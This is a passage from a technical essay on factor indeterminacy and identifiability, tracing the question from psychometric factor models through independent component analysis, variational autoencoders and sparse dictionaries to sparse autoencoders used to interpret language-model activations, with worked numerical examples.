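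The theorem does not refute Mulaik and McDonald's point, because it starts from a given sequence of variables that fits the model throughout. Peeters acknowledges that a researcher cannot get determinate factors from an arbitrary collection of items, and must choose variables with some idea of what they have in common. Peeters also doubts that the factor model suits traditional surveys, which rarely contain the hundreds or thousands of variables that practical determinacy may require. The model is better suited to images and high-throughput biological measurements.

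### Does a determinate factor have to be real?

Peeters draws a philosophical conclusion from the theorem. If the factor model adequately describes how the data arise, then successfully calculating factor scores from the observed variables justifies believing in the latent entity, even if no one can name it.

Determinacy removes one reason for doubt. When the minimum correlation is .98, it makes little difference which valid factor we choose, so whether there is one factor or many matters little in practice. Peeters is also right that whether a factor has a name is not evidence for or against its existence. But a sceptic would dispute most of what is assumed in the condition that the model describes how the data arise. If we already knew that a common cause generated the scores, we would not need a successful projection to persuade us that it exists. Knowing only that the model fits and that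 its factor is well determined does not establish that there is such a cause.

Thomson's bonds show why. Suppose each of 297 tests draws on a random quarter of 10,000 bonds. Any two tests share about 625 of their 2,500 bonds, so they correlate about .25, just as they would if a single factor had a loading of .5 on every test. The determinacy is about .99. The factor these tests determine is the total of all 10,000 bonds, which correlates √.25 = .5 with each test. This total is a real property of each pupil, and factor scores would measure it accurately. Yet no single ability acts on all the tests. Strengthening one bond improves only the tests that use it, about a quarter of them.

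A successful projection is therefore evidence that a stable quantity summarises the scores. To show that this quantity acts as one cause, researchers need the kind of evidence that VanderWeele and Vansteelandt looked for, such as a course that raises the quantity and improves every test score in proportion to the test's loading.

When there are several factors, a projection also works equally well for any choice of axes, as Peeters's own results confirm. Suppose 297 verbal tests each load .5 on a verbal ability, and 297 spatial tests each load .5 on a spatial ability uncorrelated with the first. Both abilities have a determinacy of .99, and so do the general ability and the spatial-verbal contrast that we get by rotating the axes. The projection's success supports the two-dimensional space that both pairs of axes span, but gives no reason to prefer either pair.

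## 1994 to 2020: Non-Gaussian and sparse models fix the axes under stated conditions

Rotating the factors leaves every correlation unchanged, so researchers cannot use correlations alone to choose between a model with verbal and spatial factors and one with a general factor and a verbal-spatial contrast. They usually settle the choice by requiring some loadings to be zero. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (Cui and Xu, 2026) gives the smallest patterns of zeros that suffice. The alternative is to use information in the data beyond the correlations.

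Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, took this second route. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for a linear transformation of the observed variables that makes the results as independent of one another as possible. Principal component analysis makes them only uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. A typical problem for ICA is a room in which several people talk at once and several microphones each record a different mixture of the voices. ICA researchers call the unobserved variables sources, and write

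x = As,

where each column of the mixing matrix A shows how strongly one source enters each observed variable. The columns play the part of the loadings. In this basic version there are no unique factors, so the sources account for everything in x.

### Turning two sources by 45 degrees

Take two independent sources with mean 0 and variance 1, and turn the axes by 45 degrees:

y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2,  y₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

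Whatever distributions the sources have, y₁ and y₂ also have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. If the sources are normal (Gaussian), their joint density is proportional to exp[−(s₁² + s₂²)/2], and turning the axes does not change the sum of squares. So y₁ and y₂ are also independent normal variables with variance 1, and no amount of data could show which pair is the original sources. Giving the Gaussian sources different variances would not help, because we can rescale them to variance 1 and adjust the columns of A to compensate.

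Now let each source be a fair coin with values +1 and −1. The four possible pairs (s₁, s₂) are the corners of a square. After the turn, the corners lie on the axes, so either y₁ is ±1.41 and y₂ is 0, or y₁ is 0 and y₂ is ±1.41. The correlation is still zero, but we can now work out from y₁ whether y₂ is zero, so the two are not independent. The two coordinates are independent only on the original axes.

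For sources with smooth, positive densities, a short calculation shows that this always happens unless both are Gaussian. Let g₁ and g₂ be the logarithms of the sources' densities, and suppose that y₁ and y₂ are independent too, with log densities h₁ and h₂. Then

g₁((y₁ + y₂)/√2) + g₂((y₁ − y₂)/√2) = h₁(y₁) + h₂(y₂).

Differentiate once with respect to y₁ and once with respect to y₂. The right-hand side vanishes, which leaves

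½g₁″(s₁) − ½g₂″(s₂) = 0.

Since s₁ and s₂ can vary separately, both second derivatives must equal the same constant. Each log density is therefore quadratic, so each density is Gaussian. The same steps work for a rotation by any angle except a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the sources or changes their signs.

One way to find the right axes is to measure how far each candidate is from Gaussian. The (excess) kurtosis of a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is E[s⁴] − 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, shows how it behaves in mixtures. For a turn through an angle θ,

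kurtosis of (s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ) = cos⁴θ × kurtosis of s₁ + sin⁴θ × kurtosis of s₂.

| Distribution of both sources | Original axes | Turned 22.5° | Turned 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | −2 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | −.9 | −.6 |
| Laplace (sharp peak, long tails) | 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mixtures are closer to Gaussian than the sources they contain, so the original axes are those with the most extreme kurtosis. When the sources are Gaussian, kurtosis is zero at every angle. Forré warns against treating zero kurtosis as proof of a Gaussian. A variable that is 0 two-thirds of the time and otherwise equally likely to be 1.73 or -1.73 also has zero kurtosis. Two such sources have identifiable axes, but we cannot find them using kurtosis.

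### Comon's theorem

The two-source example contains the main difficulty of the general problem. As *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) explains, we can always transform the observed variables first so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variances, after which only a rotation remains to be found. Comon's theorem gives the conditions under which the data determine it:

- the observed variables are a linear mixture of the sources, without noise;
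- there are at least as many observed variables as sources, and no column of A is a weighted sum of the others;
- the sources are mutually independent;
- at most one source is Gaussian.

Any linear transformation of x that yields independent components, one per source, then recovers the sources up to their order, sign and scale. One Gaussian source does not prevent this, because there is no second Gaussian source to rotate it with. Comon's proof required the sources to have finite variances. Eriksson and Koivunen (2004), in *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models*, showed that this requirement is unnecessary and extended the results to more kinds of sources and mixtures.

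This resolves rotation indeterminacy without requiring a researcher to choose which loadings are zero. Psychologists may have benefited from something similar without knowing it. Cui and Xu report that Rohe and Zeng showed in 2023 that varimax, a method of choosing axes from 1958, identifies the loadings under mild assumptions about distributions.

This solution has limits in psychology, however. Verbal and spatial ability probably correlate, and if so, they are not independent sources. ICA would then either fail to find independent components or return some other pair of variables. The abilities may also be too close to Gaussian for the theorem to be useful in practice. Suppose each ability were the total of 10,000 independent bonds of the kind Thomson imagined, each present or absent with equal probability. Its excess kurtosis would be −2/10,000, or −0.0002. The sampling error of a kurtosis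 estimate from N pupils is about √(24/N), so the axes would be identifiable in principle, but it would take about 600 million pupils just to reduce the error to the size of the kurtosis itself.

### Known directions, unknown values

Comon's theorem identifies the mixing matrix, and because the model has no noise, the mixture can be undone to recover the sources' values too. Factor models also include unique factors, each affecting only one observed variable, so identifying the loadings does not determine the common factors' values.

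Suppose the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, and the noise is Gaussian and independent of them. Forré proves that the data still fix the number of sources and the mixing matrix, up to the order and scale of its columns, provided that no two columns are proportional. The noise terms may be correlated. If the columns are also linearly independent and no source contains a Gaussian part that could equally well belong to the noise, the data also fix the distribution of each source and the covariances of the noise. A bounded source never contains such a part, but a coin toss plus a normal variable does.

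None of this fixes the value of a source in a particular case. Return to the four-item test, with its loadings of .8, .6, .5 and .4, and suppose that the ability f has just two levels, +1 and −1, each found in half of the pupils. Let the unique factors be normal and independent. The six correlations are the same as before, but now the whole distribution of scores fixes both the loadings and the two-level distribution of f. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a pupil has the higher level is

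P(f = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2T)),  where T = Σ λᵢxᵢ / (1 − λᵢ²).

A pupil who scores 1 on every item almost certainly has the higher level. The probability is about 70% for a pupil who scores .1 on every item and 50% for one who scores 0. Across all pupils, the best guess is wrong about 4.5% of the time.

We can now construct rival factors as Guttman did, while keeping everything that the theorem fixes. Among pupils with the same scores, the model allows any of them to have the higher level, as long as the proportion is right. If we reassign the levels to change as many pupils as possible, the new factor disagrees with the old one for about 9% of pupils, and the two correlate .82. Without any assumption about distributions, the minimum correlation was .48. Knowing the distribution therefore narrows the range of valid factors considerably, but infinitely many remain, all with the same loadings,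 the same two levels and the same independent unique factors.

The same thing happens without noise when there are more sources than observed variables, which ICA researchers call the overcomplete case. Eriksson (2004), in *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation*, distinguishes three properties of a model. A model is *identifiable* if the data fix the mixing directions, *unique* if they also fix the distributions of the sources, and *separable* if a linear transformation recovers the sources' values. Eriksson and Koivunen proved that a model in which every source is non-Gaussian is identifiable however many sources there are, as long as no two columns of A are proportional, but separation requires at least as many observed variables as sources.

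Two observed variables are in theory enough to find the mixing directions of any number of non-Gaussian sources, a result Eriksson calls striking. Under some technical conditions, including finite variances, ten observed variables can also fix the distributions of as many as 220 sources.

Three fair coins with values ±1 show what is missing. Let

x₁ = s₁ + s₃,  x₂ = s₂ + s₃.

The columns of A are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). No two are proportional and no source is Gaussian, so the directions are identifiable. If x₁ and x₂ are both 2, all three sources must be +1. If both are 0, which happens a quarter of the time, either s₃ is +1 and the other two are −1, or the reverse, with equal probability. We can define new sources that agree with the old ones except that all three change sign whenever x₁ and x₂ are both 0. The new sources are also independent fair coins and give the same x₁ and x₂, but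 each correlates only .50 with the source it replaces.

Gaussian sources are a bigger problem in overcomplete models than in Comon's setting. Eriksson points out that even one can make the mixing directions unidentifiable, since other sources may contain Gaussian parts that can be exchanged with it. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) studies which mixing matrices remain identifiable when a single source is Gaussian, a case that earlier work had left open.

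An ordinary factor model is an overcomplete mixture. The four-item test has four observed variables and five sources: f and the four unique factors. Wilson was the first to point out this shortage of observed variables, which is also why the model cannot be separable. If all five sources were independent and non-Gaussian, the data would fix the loadings completely, by Eriksson and Koivunen's result. Non-Gaussian data therefore remove rotation indeterminacy but not factor indeterminacy, because there are still more sources than observed variables.

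### When the mixture is not linear

So far each source has entered the observed variables in proportion to its amount. If the mixture x = F(s) can be any smooth, invertible function, independence no longer picks out the sources. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved this by construction in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (1999). For two observed variables, let y₁ be the percentile rank of x₁ among all cases, and y₂ the percentile rank of x₂ among cases with the same x₁. Both are uniformly distributed, and they are independent because y₂ has the same distribution at every value of x₁.

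This recipe produces independent components from almost any data, whether or not they are related to the sources. If x₁ is the sum of two sources, y₁ is a percentile rank of that sum, so it mixes both. Starting with x₂ generally gives a different pair, and suitable rotations give infinitely many more. Eriksson therefore concludes that the general nonlinear model is not separable, although restricted families of nonlinear functions can be.

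The problem became a practical one with the variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that learns a nonlinear factor model. Its decoder turns a short list of latent variables, usually independent and normal, into data such as an image. Its encoder estimates the posterior distribution of the latent variables for each image, typically as a mean and a variance for each variable. The training objective favours accurate reconstruction and penalises posteriors that are far from the *prior*, the distribution of the latent variables before we see an image. Many researchers hoped that a suitable penalty would yield a "disentangled" representation, in which, for example, one latent variable represents an object's size and another its position.

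Locatello and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that images alone cannot guarantee disentangled latent variables. Any two or more independent latent variables with a joint density can be replaced, in infinitely many ways, by new variables that have the same joint distribution but each depend on every old variable almost everywhere. If we change the decoder to match, the distribution of images stays the same.

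A nonlinear model can convert each latent variable to its percentile rank, and each rank to the corresponding value of a standard normal variable. It can then rotate these normal variables, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged if they are independent, and convert them back. For example, an object at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness has normal values of 1 and 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives .71 on both new variables (ignoring signs), which puts the object at the 76th percentile on each. Non-Gaussian sources therefore don't fix the axes of a nonlinear model, because the model can make them Gaussian first.

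Locatello and colleagues also trained 12,600 VAEs of six kinds, each designed to encourage disentanglement. They trained each kind with every combination of six strengths of that kind's penalty, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets. The true factors behind the images, such as shape, size and position, were known, so the researchers could score how well each model had separated them.

The choice among the six methods accounted for 37% of the variance in these scores, on average. The method and the strength of its penalty together accounted for 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A lucky run with a poor setting could beat an unlucky run with a good one. The researchers did not find a reliable way to pick the good runs without using the true factors. Settings that had done well on one dataset and measure beat randomly chosen settings about 81% of the time when the dataset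 and measure stayed the same, but only about 55% of the time when both changed.

The theorem and the experiment support each other only indirectly. The theorem concerns what the data alone can guarantee, but real methods also favor some solutions over others because of the network's architecture and the way it learns. These biases could have selected the right axes every time, but the experiment indicates that they did not in these six methods. It does not show how much of the variation between seeds comes from equally good solutions and how much from training runs that ended in worse ones.

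### Using information from outside the data

In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2020), Khemakhem and colleagues restored identifiability by adding an observed variable u, such as a class label or the time of a recording, that changes the distributions of the sources. The sources then have to be independent of one another only at each value of u, rather than overall.

The idea already works in the linear case. Suppose two independent Gaussian sources each have variance 1 in one condition, and variances of 4 and 1 in another. After a 45-degree rotation, the components y₁ and y₂ are uncorrelated in the first condition. In the second, each has variance 2.5 and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they correlate .60. The rotation is therefore detectable even though the sources are Gaussian in both conditions, because only axes that match the sources give uncorrelated components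 in both.

In the nonlinear version, u must change the sources in sufficiently many different ways. If each of n sources is Gaussian and u alters both its mean and its variance, the theorem requires at least 2n + 1 suitably different values of u, which is 21 for ten sources. The mixing function must also send different sets of source values to different points. Under these conditions and some technical ones, the data fix the sources up to their order and a separate transformation of each.

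The theorem allows noise with a known distribution, but the earlier limit still applies when there is noise. A noisy image is compatible with a range of source values, so even a perfectly identified model yields a posterior distribution for that image, and redrawing values from it produces a rival set of sources. The researcher also has to find a good u, which requires knowing something about the sources before the analysis starts, much as a psychologist does when setting a loading to zero.

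### Sparse dictionaries

Sparsity offers a different way of fixing the axes, and it can recover values even when there are more sources than observed variables. Suppose that each observation is a weighted sum of at most k directions from a dictionary of m directions. Hillar and Sommer (2015), in *When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data from Subsamples?*, give conditions under which both the dictionary and the amounts are unique:

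- every observation is *exactly* a combination of at most k directions, without error;
- no two different sets of amounts with at most k nonzero entries give the same observation, which means that any 2k of the directions are linearly independent;
- the data are varied enough, with many different combinations of amounts for every set of k directions.

Any other dictionary of m directions that reproduces all the data with at most k active directions at a time must then match the original, up to the order and scale of the directions. The amounts must also match after the same reordering and rescaling. The result holds for any method of finding the dictionary, and it does not require the amounts to be independent or non-Gaussian.

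For example, suppose k = 1, there are two observed variables, and the dictionary consists of the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (.6, .8). Each observation is a multiple of one direction, so a plot of the data shows three lines through the origin, and these lines give the dictionary. The observation (3, 4) must be 5 times (.6, .8), because writing it as 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1) would use two directions. The value of every source is now determined, even though there are three sources and only two observed variables, as in the example with three coins.

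For k = 2 the data lie in planes instead of lines, each spanned by two directions. We can find a direction d₁ because the plane it spans with d₂ meets the plane it spans with d₃ only along d₁ itself. This is where the variety of the data matters. If d₁ and d₂ occur only together, their plane never gets divided, and

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = (z₁ + z₂) × (d₁ + d₂)/2 + (z₁ − z₂) × (d₁ − d₂)/2.

The sum and difference directions reproduce the data equally well with equally few active directions, so rotation within the plane is again indeterminate. Sparsity alone cannot resolve this, but ICA might if z₁ and z₂ were independent and non-Gaussian.

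The condition requires examples of every set of k directions, and a dictionary of 4,096 directions has about 11.4 billion sets of three. The condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not always necessary. The argument about planes suggests that it is enough if each direction can be isolated by the other directions it appears with.

The requirement that observations be exact is harder to relax. Suppose the observation (.3, .2) in the two-variable example contains a small error. It lies .20 from the line through (1, 0) and .12 from the line through (.6, .8). If errors of that size are common, we cannot tell whether the observation came from .30 of the first direction or .34 of the third, even if we know the dictionary perfectly. Nearly parallel directions make this worse. Two directions 5 degrees apart are linearly independent and so meet the stated condition, but the points one unit along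 them are only .087 apart. Theorists therefore use stronger conditions when there is noise. Nelson and colleagues describe the best known of these, the restricted isometry property of Candès and colleagues (2005), which requires any small set of directions to be nearly perpendicular. Whether the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders come close to meeting such conditions is a separate question.

### Posterior collapse and partial indeterminacy

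Peeters considers *posterior collapse*, a familiar failure of VAEs, "merely a reflection of the classic problem of factor indeterminacy". In posterior collapse, the posterior of a latent variable is the same as its prior for every input, so the variable carries no information about the input.

In a linear model with one normal factor, the posterior has variance 1 − R², and its mean, the regression estimate, varies across inputs with variance R². If R² is 0, the posterior has mean 0 and variance 1 for every input, so it equals the prior. A collapsed latent variable is therefore a factor with a determinacy of zero. The average distance from posterior to prior, which VAE training penalises, equals ½log₂[1/(1 − R²)] bits in this model.

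| Determinacy R² | Posterior variance | Average information about the factor | Minimum correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits | −1 |
| .50 | .50 | .50 bits | 0 |
| .741 | .26 | .98 bits | .48 |
| .99 | .01 | 3.32 bits | .98 |

Only the top row shows a collapse. At R² = .50, the observed variables explain half of the factor's variance, and a researcher checking for collapse would find nothing wrong, yet two variables that both qualify as the factor can be completely uncorrelated. Every row has some degree of factor indeterminacy, so the absence of collapse does not show that the latent variables are well determined.

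The causes can also differ. Factor indeterminacy remains even when we know every parameter of the correct model, whereas collapse often depends on which model training produced. Peeters lists the usual explanations for collapse, including the approximate objective that VAEs optimise, poor local solutions and overly flexible networks. For example, a decoder that predicts each word of a sentence from the words before it can learn to generate plausible sentences while ignoring the latent variables. The latent variables then have zero determinacy in that model, even if the sentences have a common cause, such as a topic, that a different model could have inferred from them almost perfectly. Peeters is right that collapse is an extreme case of indeterminacy in the learned model, but this does not explain why training produced that model, so the other explanations are not redundant.

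Peeters also argues that models with several layers of latent variables are bound to run into collapse, because each higher layer has fewer variables below it to determine it. Peeters is right about the direction of the effect. Suppose 27 tests measure three abilities, with nine tests per ability and loadings of .5, and each ability loads .5 on one general ability. Each ability's own nine tests fix 75% of its variance, but all 27 tests fix only 41% of the variance of the general ability, which has a minimum correlation of −.18. The general ability is severely indeterminate, but a determinacy of .41 is far from collapse.

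## 2022 to 2026: Which kinds of indeterminacy carry over to sparse autoencoders

### More features than dimensions

Hillar and Sommer's theorem gives conditions under which a sparse dictionary is unique, but it assumes that the data came from one. Researchers had reason to expect this of neural networks because thousands of features could share a space of a few hundred dimensions with little overlap. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but as O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) explain in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, it has room for exponentially more if the angles may deviate slightly from 90 degrees. The cosine between two random directions in that space is typically about 0.04 in absolute value.

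The overlaps still add up. If a later layer measures a feature by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction, it also picks up about 4% of every other active feature, with a random sign. When each active feature has a value of 1, the error is about .14 with ten others active. With 500 others active, it is about 1, as large as the feature itself. A network can therefore pack in extra features only if few of them are active at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks learn to pack in extra features when the features useful to them are sparse.

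Bricken and colleagues, from the same team, first tried to train models without superposition. They gave up because a neuron can have several meanings even without it. In their example, four equally common features never occur together, each predicts a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ .82. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2 ≈ .69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

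They turned to sparse autoencoders to decompose the activations of a layer in a trained model. They hoped to find features that a person could interpret both by the inputs that activate them and by their effects on later layers, and that together explained much of what the layer does. Because they trained the autoencoder only on activations, they could use the effects on later layers as a separate check.

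### Three things a feature could be

Whether Guttman's argument applies to such features depends on how we define a feature's amount. The following distinctions are inferences from the definitions, not results from the SAE literature.

The amount may be the **encoder's output**. The encoder computes it from the activation by a fixed formula, so the same activation always gives the same amount, and no part of it is random. The regression estimate f̂ is fixed in the same way, and the encoder's output can share its weakness. f̂ varies less than the factor, and an SAE trained with a penalty on total amounts similarly tends to return amounts that are too small. If an activation contains an amount x of a single direction of length 1, minimising (x − z)² + αz gives z = x − α/2.

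A feature may instead be a **hidden cause**, such as the writer's sarcasm, that helps produce the activation along with other influences and error. The factor model, x = Dz + e, describes this case. If every coordinate has some error of its own, Guttman's theorem applies, and infinitely many variables would qualify as the writer's sarcasm even if we knew the dictionary D exactly.

Finally, a feature may be a **transmitted variable**, which the network computes from its input and passes on through this layer. Later layers receive only the activation a from this layer, so whatever they compute from it is a function g(a). (Information can also bypass the layer, but then the layer does not transmit it.) Suppose the transmitted variable were f̂ + u, where u is independent of the activation. Changing u while holding a fixed would leave g(a) unchanged, so u cannot affect anything downstream. A transmitted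 variable must therefore be a function of the activation, and cannot include an independent random part such as a coin toss.

That does not exclude every rival factor. In the four-item test, f̂ + .36(x₁² − 1) was a valid factor calculated entirely from the scores, and a later layer could compute a formula like that. We can also describe the same activation with different dictionaries, for instance by replacing two features with their sum and difference, and the later layers respond identically whichever we choose. So for transmitted variables, the open question is which decomposition of the activation to use.

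### Whether thousands of coordinates are enough

For hidden causes, the obvious remedy is Spearman's proposal to lengthen the test, since an activation with thousands of coordinates resembles a very long test. Suppose a single cause loads only .1 on each of 4,096 coordinates, whose residuals are independent. The cause accounts for 1% of each coordinate's variance, and any two coordinates correlate .01. Yet S = 4,096 × .01/.99 ≈ 41.4, so the determinacy is R² = 41.4/42.4 ≈ .976. The minimum correlation between two valid factors is then .95, so it would hardly matter which one we chose.

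This works because there is one cause and 4,096 coordinates. Peeters assumes fewer than half as many factors as observed variables, and SAEs usually have the opposite proportions. For m uncorrelated factors and p coordinates, we can add up the determinacies of all the factors. They are the diagonal entries of Λ′Σ⁻¹Λ, and writing tr for the sum of a table's diagonal entries,

R₁² + … + Rₘ² = tr(Λ′Σ⁻¹Λ) = tr(Σ⁻¹(Σ − Ψ)) = p − tr(Σ⁻¹Ψ) ≤ p.

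The average determinacy is therefore at most p/m. With 4,096 features and 512 neurons, as in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, it could not exceed .125, and the average minimum correlation could not exceed −.75. With their largest dictionary, of 131,072 features, the limits would be .004 and −.99. These limits hold even as the error variances approach zero, because weighted sums of 512 coordinates cannot recover so many uncorrelated features.

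The residuals do not behave like independent noise either. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the activation explains a large fraction of an SAE's error. This is compatible with the factor model, in which each unique factor correlates with its own observed variable. But a linear projection of the activation also accurately predicts the *size* of the error. If the errors were independent of the features and symmetric around zero, an error e and its opposite −e would be equally likely and have the same size, so no linear projection could correlate with that size. One suggested explanation is that activations contain denser components that a sparse dictionary leaves out.

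So having many coordinates is not enough to determine an SAE's features, although having many items is enough to determine the factor in a long test of one ability. Any recovery of the features has to come from sparsity, which allows the encoder to use more than weighted sums.

### When the sparsest code is the wrong one

Sparsity can also choose wrongly. Take three feature directions in a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, each of length 1:

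d₀ = (1, 0),  d₆₀ = (.50, .87),  d₁₂₀ = (−.50, .87).

The middle direction is exactly the sum of the outer two. The activation (.50, .87) therefore has several codes, each of which rebuilds it perfectly:

| Amount of d₀ | Amount of d₆₀ | Amount of d₁₂₀ | Active features | Total amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| .5 | .5 | .5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The top row is the sparsest whether we count active features or add up their amounts. If the two outer features produced the activation, the sparsest code includes a feature that is absent and omits the two that are present. We can't detect this mistake from the reconstruction error, which is zero.

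How often the sparsest code is wrong depends on how often the features occur, alone and together. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability q, always in an amount of 1. The middle feature occurs alone with probability q(1 − q)², and the outer two occur without it with probability q²(1 − q). Given this activation, the sparsest code is wrong with probability q, which is 1% for features present in 1% of inputs. But features need not be independent. If the outer two occur together without the middle one in 3% of inputs, and the middle one occurs alone in 1%, the sparsest code is wrong three times out of four.

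The problem remains when the amounts vary. If the outer features have amounts of 3 and 1, then 3d₀ + d₁₂₀ = 2d₀ + d₆₀. Both codes have two active features, so they can't be told apart by counting features. A penalty on the total amount favors the wrong code, 2d₀ + d₆₀, because its total is 3 instead of 4.

If features are hidden causes, a particular set of them was present, but the activation does not determine which. If features are transmitted variables, the codes in the table all describe the same activation, so no later layer could react differently to them.

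### When the true features are extremely sparse

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for conditions under which an SAE recovers the true features. They assume that each activation is a sum of features without noise and that the features occur independently. Their SAE uses the same weights to encode and decode, has no bias terms, and is trained on reconstruction error alone.

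They prove that an SAE with the true directions is optimal and returns the true amounts if each feature is almost always absent and no two directions form an acute angle. Almost every activation then contains at most one feature, and the encoder does not attribute it to another. The condition on angles excludes the example above, where neighbouring directions are 60 degrees apart. It is also very restrictive, because a space of p dimensions has room for at most 2p such directions. For 512 neurons the limit is 1,024, so a dictionary of 4,096 directions cannot meet the condition.

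Cui and colleagues also state that this solution is unique, but uniqueness requires a further assumption. If the true directions in a plane are right, left, up and down, a dictionary with all four turned by 45 degrees rebuilds (1, 0) from .71 of each of the two nearest directions, and it rebuilds every other activation just as accurately. Rotation indeterminacy returns because the training objective contains no sparsity term. An SAE that kept only the largest amount would rule out the turned dictionary, which could no longer rebuild (1, 0).

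When features are less sparse, even an SAE with the right directions can return the wrong amounts. In one of their examples, three directions in a plane are 120 degrees apart and the true amounts are .7, .5 and .3, but the SAE returns .3, 0 and 0. Because the three directions add up to zero, amounts of .4, .2 and 0 would give the same activation, and no method could tell from the activation alone that each amount was really .3 higher. The SAE's amounts also fail to rebuild the activation, which a better encoder could have done exactly by returning .4, .2 and 0.

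In a test with 200 artificial features in 20 coordinates, SAE features responded to fewer true features on average as the true features became sparser. This agrees with the theory, although 200 directions in 20 dimensions cannot all avoid acute angles. Cui and colleagues also tested a remedy on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, by giving more weight in training to dimensions that seemed less mixed. They used one language model to summarise the texts that most strongly activated a feature, and another to predict from the summary which other texts would activate it. The predictions improved by 3.8 percentage points on average across Pythia's 12 layers. The features became easier to describe, but they may be no closer to Pythia's true features, which nobody knows. Cui and colleagues reasonably conclude that researchers should treat SAEs as "an approximation tool". They also claim that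 full recovery is impossible at realistic sparsity, but their proof covers only one simplified kind of SAE.

### When features rarely occur together

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several features per activation. In their illustration, a sentence mentions a muddy footprint and a broken window, and a model needs both features to predict the word "burglary". They assume that activations are exact sums of features with no negative amounts, and that:

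- each activation contains at most s features, where s stays fixed as the total number of features n grows;
- a feature has a substantial average amount when it is present;
- of the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below 1/√n;
- different feature directions are nearly perpendicular.

Under these conditions, when n is large, the data determine the feature directions almost exactly, apart from order, scale and *feature splitting*. In feature splitting, another valid dictionary may replace one feature with several narrower ones whose directions combine to give the original. The theorem applies even if the number of features is not known in advance.

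The limit on co-occurrence is the least plausible condition for language. With 4,096 features, 1/√n is about 1.6%. A feature for French legal terms would presumably occur only in French text, so if French text is also a feature, the share of the legal feature's occurrences that coincide with it is 100%. Any pair in which one feature is a special case of another violates the condition. In simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions, Chen and colleagues found that recovery fell sharply as the largest such share approached 1/√n, which is about 6% in that case.

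Even if the data determine the dictionary, training may not find it. Chen and colleagues therefore also prove that a particular training method finds all the features, with high probability, in a fixed number of steps. The method adjusts each SAE feature's bias to control how often the feature is active. The proof assumes random feature directions, features of roughly balanced frequency and sufficient strength, and a simplified SAE in which each feature learns independently.

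The theorem also requires an enormous SAE. If three equally strong features occur in each activation and each SAE feature is active 1% of the time, it needs about 100³, or a million, SAE features for every true one. Chen and colleagues' simulations succeeded with three or fewer per true feature. They explain that in practice, once one SAE feature has learned a direction, it removes that direction from the reconstruction error, so the others do not learn it again. The proof leaves out this effect, so it does not fully explain why the method works.

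They then trained SAEs with about 66,000 features on three layers of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their method reconstructed activations about as well as the popular approach of keeping only the k largest amounts. Because the true features were unavailable, they could measure only whether runs with different seeds agreed, not whether the SAEs recovered those features.

### Same dictionary, different codes

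Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as this kind of agreement. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two training runs on unlimited data must give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same amounts, apart from order and sign. If two runs disagree, at least one has failed to find the true features. Agreement doesn't prove that either run found them, because both might have made the same mistake.

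A stable dictionary provably does not guarantee stable amounts of each feature. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (.89, .45) and (.45, .89), and an encoder may use two at a time. It can write the activation (1, 1) as 1 of each of the first two, or as about .75 of each of the other two. If amounts may be negative, either pair can rebuild every point in the plane. One encoder could therefore always use the first pair and another the second, with identical reconstructions and no active feature in common. The proof uses an extreme dictionary, in which all the directions lie in a space with only as many dimensions as there are active features, so it may not describe what SAEs usually learn.

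The restricted isometry property rules this out. Stated exactly, it requires that, for every sufficiently sparse set of amounts z,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

with δ well below 1. Different sparse codes then give clearly different activations. The dictionary at 0, 60 and 120 degrees fails this test, because z = (1, −1, 1) has a squared length of 3 but Dz is zero. Nobody can check every set of 40 directions out of 4,096, so Nelson and colleagues require the property only for the sets that arise by pooling the active features of two actual activations.

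They prove that two SAEs whose dictionaries satisfy this weaker property must nearly agree in both directions and amounts, provided that:

- both SAEs rebuild almost every activation with little error;
- features occur in varied combinations, so that no two of them always appear together;
- the amounts within each combination vary enough to fill out some region of possible values.

The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero along with the reconstruction error. While checking the proof with the proof assistant Lean, Nelson and colleagues found that their original version of the last condition was too weak, and replaced it. They do not claim that such an SAE finds the features that generated the data, or that the agreement extends to other kinds of input.

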